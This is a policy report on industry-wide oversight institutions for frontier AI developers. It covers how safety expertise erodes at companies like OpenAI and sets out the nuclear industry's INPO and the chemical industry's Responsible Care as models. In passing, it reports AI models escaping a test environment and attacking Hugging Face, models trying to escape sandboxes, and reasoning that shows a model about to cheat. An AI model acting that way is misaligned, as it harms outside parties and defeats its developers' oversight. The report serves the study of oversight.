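# Industry-wide oversight institutions for frontier AI developers

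## What safety expertise at an AI developer is, and how it is lost

Industry-wide oversight institutions set standards for several competing companies, inspect them, pass information among them or pay for work that all of them need. The nuclear power, chemical and stockbroking industries in the United States have had such bodies for decades, but they are new in artificial intelligence. There they would cover the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Among the best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their own staff have much of the knowledge needed to judge the dangers of their models. If a company lets that knowledge decay, outsiders may not notice until something goes wrong.

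Safety staff at these companies do roughly four kinds of work. They test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network unaided. They study alignment, the problem of getting a model to act on the goals its makers intend. They secure models against theft and against the models' own attempts to escape test environments. They also advise on release, which includes writing the safety report that usually accompanies a launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company combines these tasks. A model moves from research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) to use by employees and then by the public, with a safety review before each step. A staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

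### Skill, memory and authority

Here, safety-relevant expertise means the skills, records and judgement people need to find, measure and reduce a model's dangers, and the standing to be heard. A company can lose one part of this expertise while keeping the others.

Skill is the ability to do the work, such as designing a test that measures what it should or recognising in a model's written reasoning that it is about to cheat. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and documents do not capture. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that people learn to evaluate frontier systems by building them, so expertise collects inside the developers and the gap between them and any outside body widens each year.

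Memory is knowledge of past failures and of why a given precaution exists. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI can learn from earlier disasters, repeats the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". A newcomer who does not know about the accident that led to a checklist item sees the item only as a delay. Memory can fail even when nobody leaves. In April 2025 a former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, that safety procedures were so siloed that staff could not tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

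Authority is the power to change a decision. A tester may have the skill to find a flaw and remember that a similar one caused trouble before, but still lack the authority to delay a launch.

### Departures, poaching and dissolved teams

Most of the examples with known dates come from OpenAI, whose reorganisations the press has followed closely. Less has been reported about other companies, but that is poor evidence that their teams are more stable.

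OpenAI's Superalignment team was responsible for working out how to safely build AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024 both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and the company disbanded the team. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, considered this alarming by OpenAI's own standards, since the company itself had said that what it was building was dangerous. The team may have lacked authority well before then. According to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete, it never received the computing power that OpenAI had promised it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks), left in October 2024, and the company absorbed his team into other departments. By then, Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported, OpenAI had lost the majority of its most safety-conscious employees within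 a year, while its total headcount had grown from about 770 to 1,700. In February 2026 the company also dissolved its Mission Alignment team.

The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in December 2023 to track catastrophic risks, lasted longer but repeatedly lost its leader. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in the spring of 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If that is right, his reassignment left safety staff with less authority, even though OpenAI kept his expertise.

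In July 2026, the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left after two years in the role, and OpenAI placed its safety teams under a new vice-president for research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in less than two years that the company had put safety under a research leader. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of the month, only weeks after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI denied the report, but the dispute is narrower than it first seems, as Constantin (2026) shows in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Both sides agree that separate senior staff are now responsible for biological and cyber risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI adds that these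 leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. It remains unclear whether anyone is still responsible for seeing how the risks combine. Having all the leaders report to one person partly addresses this, though Jain had taken over only that July, at first on an interim basis.

AI developers also hire each other's staff. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (August 2026) describes a small circle of researchers moving between companies that also invest in one another and share cloud providers. It notes that frequent departures interrupt projects and that research depends on institutional knowledge. Most of its examples are people who make models more capable, but one is Lilian Weng, who led safety at OpenAI until November 2024. She then helped found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and in the summer of 2026 she reportedly rejoined OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve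 their successors, apparently not on safety.

Poaching harms the industry as a whole less than it harms the company that loses the person. When John Schulman, OpenAI's alignment lead, moved to Anthropic in August 2024, another frontier developer gained his skill. Less institutional memory transfers, because the incident records stay behind and confidentiality limits what a recruit may share. Recruits bring almost no authority with them, since they have to earn it again.

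### Pressure to release

A company can also weaken its safety expertise without moving any staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions were not "very fair". The same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Google had also not yet published a report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many then considered the most capable model available.

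David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches and helped to draft its preparedness framework, resigned in October 2026. He wrote that the company's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's account is one person's, but few people had a better view of that process. Haste would likely weaken each part of expertise. Testers with only a few days would rerun existing tests rather than develop new ones, nobody would write up near misses, and anyone who wanted another week would have to justify it to colleagues who were waiting.

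### Normalization of deviance

The slowest kind of loss is the gradual acceptance of warning signs, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called "normalization of deviance" in her study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. People repeat a practice that violates safety norms, nothing bad happens, and the organisation comes to regard the practice as normal. This can happen without bad intent. The managers who approved the *Challenger* launch sincerely believed that it was safe.

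In September 2026 Barkett and colleagues applied the idea to frontier developers. They take four mechanisms from the research on organisational failure:

- Production pressure turns safety work into friction, and those who urge caution find that they must prove the danger.
- False assurance from prior success treats the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy is the ordinary effect of divided labour and reporting lines, which keep a warning from the people who could act on it.
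- Erosion of independent oversight sets in as the overseer and the company become collaborators.

Each of the three historical cases illustrates some of these. Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers had recorded erosion of the O-ring seals in the shuttle's booster rockets over several years, and each flight that returned safely made the next approval easier. On 27 January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching in freezing weather. They could not prove that the seals would fail, and managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next day, killing all seven astronauts.

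The problem at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was structural secrecy. Operators had got used to handling small anomalies without reporting or analysing them, and the written procedures no longer matched actual practice. When a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave contradictory readings that nobody had trained the operators to handle, and part of the reactor core melted.

Under pressure from a new Airbus, Boeing modified an old design to make the 737 MAX and added software that pushed the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who objected. This comes close to what students of regulation call capture, where an overseer serves the firms it oversees. Capture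 doesn't require bribery, and in this case decades of good relations and dependence on Boeing's experts had replaced checking.

Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms at the frontier developers: competition to release first, clean test results treated as proof of safety, safety teams separated from the people who decide on deployment, and safety policies that the companies write, apply and enforce themselves. They conclude that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards failure.

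The argument shows how competent people come to ignore a warning. As its proponents concede, it does not establish how often that ends in disaster, because they chose three famous failures with thorough records and no company that faced the same pressures without an accident. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review supports the claim that the pattern is common, but it also suggests that the pattern is a weak predictor of disaster, since most of those industries run safely most of the time. The comparison with physical engineering is also loose, because no measure of whether a model will behave is as firm as an engineer's measurement of a worn seal. AI developers have also discussed their own possible failures far more than NASA or Boeing had.

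The paper's most useful contribution may be a test that it proposes but does not run. If companies are learning, they should revise their safety policies after new safety information appears; if they are drifting, they should loosen those policies after competitors make moves. OpenAI's record offers some evidence for each. In April 2025, according to its former safety researcher Steven Adler, OpenAI quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models that it had specially trained to do well in risky fields such as bioengineering. But after the Hugging Face attack, it cut frontier training off from the live internet and asked for stronger evidence of alignment. Two changes at one company are too few to show whether companies are learning or drifting. For now, the analogy justifies looking for drift but does not prove that it is happening.

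### The companies' reply and what would test it

The developers answer that spreading safety work through the organisation strengthens it. Anthropic told Mint that safety was embedded across its main teams and "not siloed into one function" (*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*). OpenAI said in 2025 that it had distributed preparedness work among teams for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. It also defended turnover, saying that changing the chair of its Safety Advisory Group every year balances continuity of knowledge with fresh views.

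This reply is partly right. A safety specialist who sits with the builders sees problems early, and a separate team can end up writing memos that nobody reads. Turnover is also high among AI researchers of every kind, so a departure from a safety team may have nothing to do with safety. But the reply mostly concerns skill. Specialists spread across teams may keep their skills while nobody maintains a shared record of failures, and a specialist who reports to a manager with a launch date has less authority than one who does not. Barkett and colleagues recommend instead that safety staff have a reporting line independent of release schedules.

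Three measurements would settle much of the disagreement: how many safety staff there are, how long they stay compared with other researchers, and how often they have stopped or delayed a release.

No developer is known to publish retention figures. The best available estimate of safety staffing comes from a search of LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles that the London firm Glass.ai carried out for Mint. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. The count was generous in including fellows on temporary contracts, but such a search also misses people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, and Anthropic objected in particular to the figure of 119 for its safety staff. All three declined to give their own counts, which could settle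 the dispute.

The public record shows some outcomes of decisions about whether to stop a release, but little about how those decisions were made. OpenAI says that it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. This is evidence that safety concerns can delay work there, but it doesn't show who asked for the delay or how many earlier objections managers overruled. Barkett and colleagues also propose that companies record every safety objection and answer it in writing, which would make it possible to count the overruled objections.

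Developers publish some information related to these measures, but not the measures themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that between 6% and 12% of its computing resources, depending on the task, went to safety monitoring, and OpenAI described six previously unreported incidents in which its models had behaved in concerning ways. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* notes that OpenAI's reporting is voluntary and that no industry-wide standard for such disclosures exists. Incident reports help preserve memory of what happened, including at other companies that read them. The share of computing resources spent on safety monitoring is weak evidence of whether experienced people stay or whether anyone listens to them.

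### Why one company may do too little

Even a well-run developer has a reason to spend less on safety than would be good for everyone. It pays the salaries and accepts the delays that its safety work requires, but receives only part of the benefit. If one company's model causes a serious accident, strangers suffer the harm, and every other developer may face public distrust and hurried legislation. The Hugging Face attack was a small example, because the first company harmed had not built the models. Each developer therefore gains when its rivals are careful and is tempted to leave the safety work to them, which economists call free riding.

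Self-interest gives developers some reason to invest in safety. After the attack, for example, OpenAI had to rebuild research systems and slow its releases. Self-interest leads to too little safety only to the extent that losses fall on others, and nobody has measured that share for frontier AI. Competitors have acted on this reasoning before, as when American nuclear operators founded a common safety body after Three Mile Island. A common body can spread the cost of safety work and retain knowledge that individual firms lose. It can also be captured by the companies that fund it, or fail to confront the weakest of them.

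Five questions help to tell such arrangements apart, and they apply to every case that follows:

1. Who must join? A body that the most reckless company can stay out of, or leave, protects the others only in part.
2. Who pays? Money from the members secures a budget and gives them influence; if payment is optional, free riding returns.
3. Who sees inside? An inspector who receives a finished model and a report knows much less than one who can talk to the staff and read the incident records.
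4. What happens to a member or an employee who breaks ranks? For a company that ignores the rules the answer may be a fine, exclusion or nothing; for an employee who reports a danger it may be protection or dismissal.
5. How do people pass on skill? Documents preserve some of it, but tacit knowledge moves mainly when experienced people work beside others, on inspection teams, on secondment or in training.

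## Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the safety body that American nuclear operators founded in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since. It writes standards, inspects and grades plants, and trains people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors, checks whether plants comply with federal rules, while INPO judges them against standards of "excellence" that its members helped to write and that often go further than the rules.

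INPO describes how it works in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the NRC published in May 2026. INPO is a non-profit company with 22 members, down from 27 at the time of an earlier edition, the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. Dues supply most of its budget of about $110 million, and each member pays according to how many sites and reactors it has. The board consists of INPO's chief executive and the chief executives of member companies, and a council of 10 to 15 outsiders advises them. Because the chapter is INPO's own account, it is a better guide to the rules and procedures than to how well they work.

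### Why the operators wanted inspectors

The Kemeny Commission, a presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island, helped persuade the industry to police itself. The operators also had their own reasons, which Joseph Rees summed up in the title of his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. The public doesn't distinguish much between one company's reactor and another's, so a company with a spotless record could lose its plants because of another company's mistake. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes how, after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States stalled and Germany went on to close its reactors.

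The operators also had money at stake in each other's plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires them to carry insurance and determines who pays after a nuclear accident. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made the operators realise, belatedly, that the Act had made them each other's insurers. He calls this a "suicide pact" and considers it the main reason for INPO's creation. Money and public opinion both gave the operators the same reason to act in 1979, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

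Companies that share a fate can still free ride, but each has a reason to want inspectors in the others' plants, and to get them there it must let inspectors into its own. If the nuclear operators had adopted only a code of conduct without inspectors, as the chemical industry did at first, they would have had to rely on each other's word. Rees called the system they built "communitarian regulation" and argued, against the conventional view of the time, that an industry could regulate itself remarkably well.

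### How an evaluation works

INPO monitors a plant's performance before a team arrives. Operators send in performance data every month, and an INPO monitoring leader, who follows about six plants, looks for early signs of decline. Twice a quarter, the plant's managers receive a summary of how INPO thinks they are doing.

INPO inspects plants on site about every two years, alternating between a full peer review and a smaller visit. The full review follows the programme of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an international counterpart that operators founded after the Chernobyl accident. The full review team has roughly 18 to 25 people, including experienced staff from other companies' plants. The smaller visit has a core team of four, and INPO adds people if the plant has been doing badly.

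The full team examines nine areas: operations, maintenance, engineering, radiological protection, chemistry, training, emergency preparedness, fire protection and industrial safety. It also examines how well these areas are coordinated, for example whether maintenance staff and control-room operators plan their work jointly. Team members watch operating crews handle simulated emergencies and, where they can, observe the plant during a refuelling shutdown, when the workload is heaviest. Throughout the visit they look at safety culture, which INPO defines as the values and behaviours that make nuclear safety the overriding priority.

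The plant then receives a score from 1 (best) to 5. In *Excellence at the Core*, an article from the electrical workers' union IBEW, former INPO evaluator Steve Geier explained the difference between good and bad scores using a worker who hangs a safety tag on the wrong relay. At a plant that scores 1, this mistake is extremely rare and the worker catches it in a self-check, while at a plant that scores 4, it may happen repeatedly and nobody notices until someone is at risk. Geier said evaluators look past new policies, which he called "new paint", and check whether people behave differently.

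The team reports its results to the company's chief executive in person at an exit meeting. Besides the score, the executive often hears the team's subjective impressions, which INPO openly describes as intuitive and which are meant to flag trouble before it shows up in the figures. The team thus passes tacit knowledge, such as an experienced operator's unease about a control room, directly to the person with the most authority to act on it.

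INPO expects the company to fix the weaknesses and checks that it has done so. If the company is unresponsive, INPO increases the pressure in stages. INPO's chief executive speaks to the company's chief executive, and then to the company's board of directors if necessary. The company may have to appear before INPO's own board, where it faces the heads of other nuclear companies, whose plants are also at risk from its failings. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

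Entergy's Arkansas Nuclear One plant shows how much a grade can change. In 2013 a crane collapsed while workers were replacing a 525-ton generator part, killing a 24-year-old worker and injuring at least eight other people. Months later a transformer exploded. Entergy had bought a replacement transformer and planned to install it in 2009, but postponed the work. The plant's ratings fell sharply, and INPO reportedly gave it a 3. Entergy sent in new managers, who spent money on the site and began consulting the union. Seven years after the accidents, the plant received a 1, its first since 2006.

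The union credits its own training programme for much of the recovery, so its account calls for some caution. The case is good evidence that managers care about the grade, but weaker evidence that the grade gives early warning, because in the union's account the low ratings came after the accidents had already made the plant's problems plain.

### The insurer and the regulator

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. Its grades carry weight partly because an insurer and a regulator stand behind them.

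The insurer is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual whose members are the operators it insures. It covers damage to the plants themselves, and Captive International's *AM Best gives Nuclear Electric Insurance Excellent rating* (2019) reported that it underwrites essentially all such cover for American nuclear utilities. NEIL's members have instructed INPO to send NEIL their evaluation reports, which the insurer reads for problems that could affect whether a plant is insurable. A union official quoted by IBEW compared the INPO grade to a credit score, because a better one brings lower premiums. He called the difference between a top grade and a lower one significant but gave no figure.

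Mutual insurance also makes each member pay for the others' accidents. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for the South Texas Project plant set a premium of $4.785 million for the year and allowed a later charge of ten times that amount, $47.85 million. NEIL can impose such a charge on every member, though Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* reports that it has never done so. Each member therefore has a direct interest in whether other companies are replacing their old transformers.

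A separate pool, American Nuclear Insurers, covers liability to the public. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes how the pool inspects each site and adds a surcharge to the premium if it finds problems. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues that insurers can act as regulators. The ratings from these inspections correlate with NRC reports and with an INPO safety index. This does not show that INPO's judgement sets the surcharge, because the correlation would also appear if all three organisations noticed the same weaknesses.

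Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, suspension from INPO could force a plant to shut down, because an operator cannot legally run a reactor without insurance.

The NRC has more direct power because it can revoke a licence. It sorts plants into columns by performance, and Arkansas Nuclear One spent years in Column 4, one step above the category that precedes a forced shutdown. The only other plant rated that low, Pilgrim in Massachusetts, closed. When INPO finds something that a company must report to the NRC, it tells the company's managers. If the company fails to report a violation of federal rules, INPO is responsible for ensuring that the NRC is informed. Managers therefore know that if they ignore INPO, the NRC may step in.

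Outsiders who considered copying INPO saw a regulator's backing as essential. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Bill Reilly, co-chair of the presidential commission on the spill, proposed a similar body for offshore drilling. He wanted it "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). In its final report, the commission also saw a self-policing body as a supplement to government oversight, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

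The NRC may now be weakening that backing. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has also justified plans for fewer NRC inspections by citing the industry's robust safety culture. This risks using INPO's success to justify reducing the government oversight that contributed to it.

### How INPO sustains skill

Much of INPO's work is sharing knowledge between companies, though its inspections receive most of the attention. It shares knowledge by accrediting training, lending staff and circulating reports of what has gone wrong.

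#### Accredited training

INPO runs the National Academy for Nuclear Training, which oversees how utilities train the people who operate and maintain their plants. INPO's staff evaluate each training programme against written criteria, and a separate body, the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, decides whether to accredit it. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, says the board has between 16 and 24 members, who come from the nuclear industry, universities and industrial training in other sectors, along with people nominated by the NRC. Five members sit on each case, and three of them must come from outside the nuclear utilities.

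The panel can renew a programme's accreditation, put the programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Renewal comes up every six years. Since 1993 a federal regulation known as the training rule has required plants to train their staff systematically, and the NRC accepts the board's standards as meeting it. NRC staff may observe the board and join INPO's teams in the field. Place said accreditation is the only INPO activity tied directly to NRC regulation.

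This arrangement guards against decline that is easy to miss. For example, when a company cuts its training budget, experienced staff carry on and nothing visible happens for years. A periodic outside review exposes the cut much sooner, and having a majority of outsiders on each panel makes it harder for utilities to excuse each other.

#### People on loan

INPO has about 305 permanent employees. Utilities also lend it employees for 18 to 24 months. Together with liaison staff, these loaned employees make up about a third of its technical staff. For shorter jobs, such as a single evaluation, INPO expected the industry to supply about 650 people in 2025. INPO also lends a few of its permanent employees to utilities. Place, for example, ran nuclear operations at the utility Xcel Energy while on loan.

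Staff loans keep INPO's inspectors current, because many of them were running a plant a year or two earlier and will soon do so again. The companies also benefit, because an operator who helps inspect another company's plant sees how different people solved a familiar problem and brings that knowledge home without anyone having to write it down. When a plant asks for help with a particular task, INPO tries to send someone from another plant who does that task especially well.

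Companies lend some of their best people for inspections, which many firms would refuse to do. Utilities are probably more willing because most have not competed closely with each other. Some now do in certain regions, and INPO's members have agreed not to use what they learn through it for competitive advantage. Inspectors on loan also have a potential conflict of interest, because the company they grade may later send the team that grades their own plant. INPO responds that its permanent staff lead the work and that low standards anywhere endanger everyone. This should discourage leniency but cannot rule it out.

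#### Shared reports of what went wrong

Members must report events and equipment failures to a common database. They report the most urgent cases to INPO within six business days and less urgent ones within about a month, and they submit a final report on routine matters within 90 days. INPO's analysts screen each report, look for patterns across the industry, and publish the important findings at four levels. Findings at the two lower levels inform members of an event or trend, and those at the two upper levels contain recommendations that every member must act on. At a plant's next evaluation, the visiting team checks whether it has acted on them.

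Because of this check, the system does more than store reports. Plants can easily file and forget near misses, particularly those that happened elsewhere. Under this system, a failure at one plant can create an obligation for all the others, and an inspector later asks what they did about it.

In 2016, for example, INPO noticed a rise in events that stemmed from weak basic skills among reactor operators. It issued a report at the highest level and sent teams on more than 20 visits in 2017 and 2018 to watch operators in training and on the job. It says these skills have since shown lasting improvement. INPO is also working with two other industry organisations to build a large language model from more than 40 years of its records. Place hopes the model will help pass on knowledge as older staff retire.

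INPO also offers leadership courses for every level from first-line supervisor up, a four-week reactor course with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for utility executives without a nuclear background, and a course with Emory University for new board directors. These courses matter more for authority than for skill, because a director who understands how a reactor fails is better placed to back an engineer who wants to shut one down.

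The problem remains. In 2024 INPO issued a new standard on "proficiency" because it had found gaps in that area, and the industry expects to need many more workers as it extends the lives of old plants and builds new ones.

### Evidence on safety and reliability

American nuclear plants run well by most measures. At the end of 2024, the median capability factor, roughly the share of its full output a plant could deliver, exceeded 93%. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates were near record lows. No American plant has had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since INPO began.

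Unplanned reactor shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years. INPO aims to halve the number of "consequential events", its term for precursors of more serious events, between 2021 and 2030. In its chapter of the NRC report, dated January 2025, INPO acknowledged that this was "proving to be challenging". A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its target every year. Neither source gives the number of events, so it is unclear how far the two accounts conflict.

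The study that INPO's supporters cite is an MIT master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998). Khan simulated how information flows between INPO and the industry, then linked the simulation to an existing model of a nuclear utility so that the simulated plants could learn from what INPO circulated. According to Camacho, the results showed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output, even where INPO had acted for the sake of safety, but he reports no figure for either effect. The size of these effects depends on how readily the model lets plants learn. The thesis is therefore useful as a coherent account of how INPO could improve performance, but it does not measure how much INPO actually improved it.

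A real measurement would need plants outside INPO for comparison, and there have been none, because every operator joined. Several other things changed over the same years:

- **Regulation** became stricter. The NRC had given Three Mile Island B grades before the accident, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* recounts, and it overhauled its rating system afterwards. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more rules and tougher enforcement, and traces any real safety culture back to the protest movements against nuclear plants.
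- **Learning** happens without an institute. Operators who run the same reactors for decades would probably have improved anyway, though perhaps more slowly and with each company repeating the others' mistakes.
- **Ageing** works in the opposite direction. Cracking and corrosion cost the plants a lot of output in the 1980s and 1990s, so steady performance from older equipment is more impressive than it looks. But owners also replaced many worn parts, and some of the improvement comes from that.
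- **Closures** have changed which plants are left to count. At least ten shut between 2013 and about 2020, mostly because they were losing money, and the average rises if weaker plants are the ones to go.

Even the industry's lobby, the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits INPO only in part. Its *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) also lists the utilities' own culture, a strong NRC and the NRC's shift towards rules based on risk. The government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory attributes higher output in the decade before 1997 to modified plants, better practice and better training, and describes the programme behind the increase as "partly due" to INPO.

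INPO's record on narrower problems offers another kind of evidence. Failures of main generators doubled between 1999 and 2003. INPO began special visits in 2004, suspended them once performance improved, and started monitoring generators again in 2016 when reliability problems reappeared. The visits may have caused the improvement, or INPO may have stepped in when failures were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. On balance, INPO probably made plants safer and more reliable, since the mechanisms are plausible and many different observers give it some credit, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement it caused.

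### Davis-Besse and the secrecy of grades

INPO's best-known failure came to light in March 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through cracks and eaten a hole in the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the highly pressurized coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years despite INPO's evaluations and the NRC's inspections.

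The failure at Davis-Besse happened despite the industry's expertise and past experience. The industry had set up a programme on the degradation of the materials involved in 1998, and INPO had been sending teams to examine steam generators since 1996. None of this led anyone with authority to shut down the plant and inspect it. Davis-Besse was a case of normalization of deviance inside a system designed to catch it, and it suggests that inspectors who visit every two years can come to accept much the same things as the staff they inspect.

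INPO responded by adding more specialised checks. In 2003 it began review visits on leaks and corrosion in reactor cooling systems, and in November 2004 it published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. INPO's own history of the visits mentions only "several notable events" and does not name Davis-Besse.

INPO keeps its grades and plant reports confidential, forbids members to share them, and asks members to keep its documents out of lawsuits. It argues that people speak frankly to evaluators only if they trust that nobody will use their words against them or their company. This is plausible, since a control-room operator who expected to read his remarks in a newspaper would say less. An evaluation team might also hesitate to give a low grade if it knew that the grade would affect the company's share price.

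But because INPO's grades are secret, people who live near a plant cannot find out that its peers consider it badly run. Investors and local officials can't add their own pressure, and researchers can't test whether low grades predict accidents, which would settle much of the argument about whether INPO works. Secrecy also protects INPO, because outsiders might never learn that it had given a dangerous plant a good grade.

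INPO's secrecy is easier to defend because the NRC publishes its own assessments of the same plants, which gives the public a source of information that doesn't depend on INPO. An industry body without such a regulator would have a much weaker case for secrecy, and INPO's own case weakens if the NRC inspects less. One compromise would be to publish each plant's grade a few years late and keep the reports private. INPO would lose some candour, but outsiders could check its judgement against what later happened at the plants.

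### The start-ups that have not joined

INPO has never had the legal power to make anyone join. This mattered little while a few dozen utilities ran similar reactors, but dozens of newer companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, now plan to build small or unconventional reactors. In April 2026 Camacho found that Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme for advanced reactors that belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. The pilot's goal was to have reactors sustaining fission by 4 July that year.

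Oklo said that it hoped to join INPO as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join but made no commitment. The other four either did not reply or did not say. Aalo said that INPO's model may not suit small reactors and that it wanted to see how the NRC would oversee them before committing, though it would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, said that these companies question any cost that does not directly help them make money, and that newcomers who have never seen what INPO does for a plant's reliability tend to regard it as red tape. Many also worry about protecting their designs. Place told Gallier that INPO was negotiating nondisclosure agreements so that developers could talk to it without giving away intellectual property.

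INPO's position is better than the count suggests. Full membership is for companies that hold a licence, and most of these firms have yet to build anything. INPO has a separate programme for suppliers, which has 11 reactor vendors, including newer companies such as TerraPower and X-energy. It had signed nondisclosure agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. Place said that these together made up most of the front-runners, and that INPO had not spoken to some of the companies in the pilot.

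INPO argues to the newcomers that an accident at any reactor would hurt the whole industry, and that recovering from even a simple unexpected shutdown costs about $10 million. It has set up a committee where new companies can say what they need, and it is adapting its accreditation process for them. It also notes that pumps, turbines and human error will be much the same in any reactor, and that it has already helped bring an unconventional gas-cooled reactor into service in China.

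The shared-fate argument is weaker for a reactor start-up than it was for the utilities that founded INPO. A utility in 1979 could lose billions of dollars in working reactors if another company had an accident. A start-up with one design on paper has much less to lose, and it benefits from the existing fleet's good record whether or not it helps to maintain that record. In this respect, reactor start-ups are closer to AI developers than the old utilities are.

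The pressures that kept the utilities in INPO may later apply to some of these companies. Any company that licenses a plant under either of the NRC's two established procedures will have to meet the training rule, which gives it a practical reason to deal with INPO. A pilot reactor with Department of Energy authorisation can start up without an NRC licence, and Place said that INPO had not yet decided what role it would play there. Insurers could provide some of the missing pressure, since they already consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

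## The chemical industry: Responsible Care

Like the nuclear operators, American chemical producers were judged as a group, but they responded with a written code and at first had no inspectors. In 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another, except those living within a few miles of a plant.

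In the late 1980s the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council (ACC), launched Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

### What members promised and who checked

Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which covered pollution, process safety, employees' health, distribution, the safe use of products and emergency planning with the local community. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that the codes required effort but not results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

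Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify the report. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. Its directors were executives of chemical companies, and antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other. The association therefore used what one director called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist": it relied on embarrassment at meetings of chief executives, and later also offered help to companies that were making slow progress.

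Expulsion might not have hurt a company much anyway. Jennifer Nash notes in a chapter for the National Academies that a company can enjoy many of the benefits of a trade association, such as the results of its lobbying, without belonging to it.

### Why a code can attract the wrong companies

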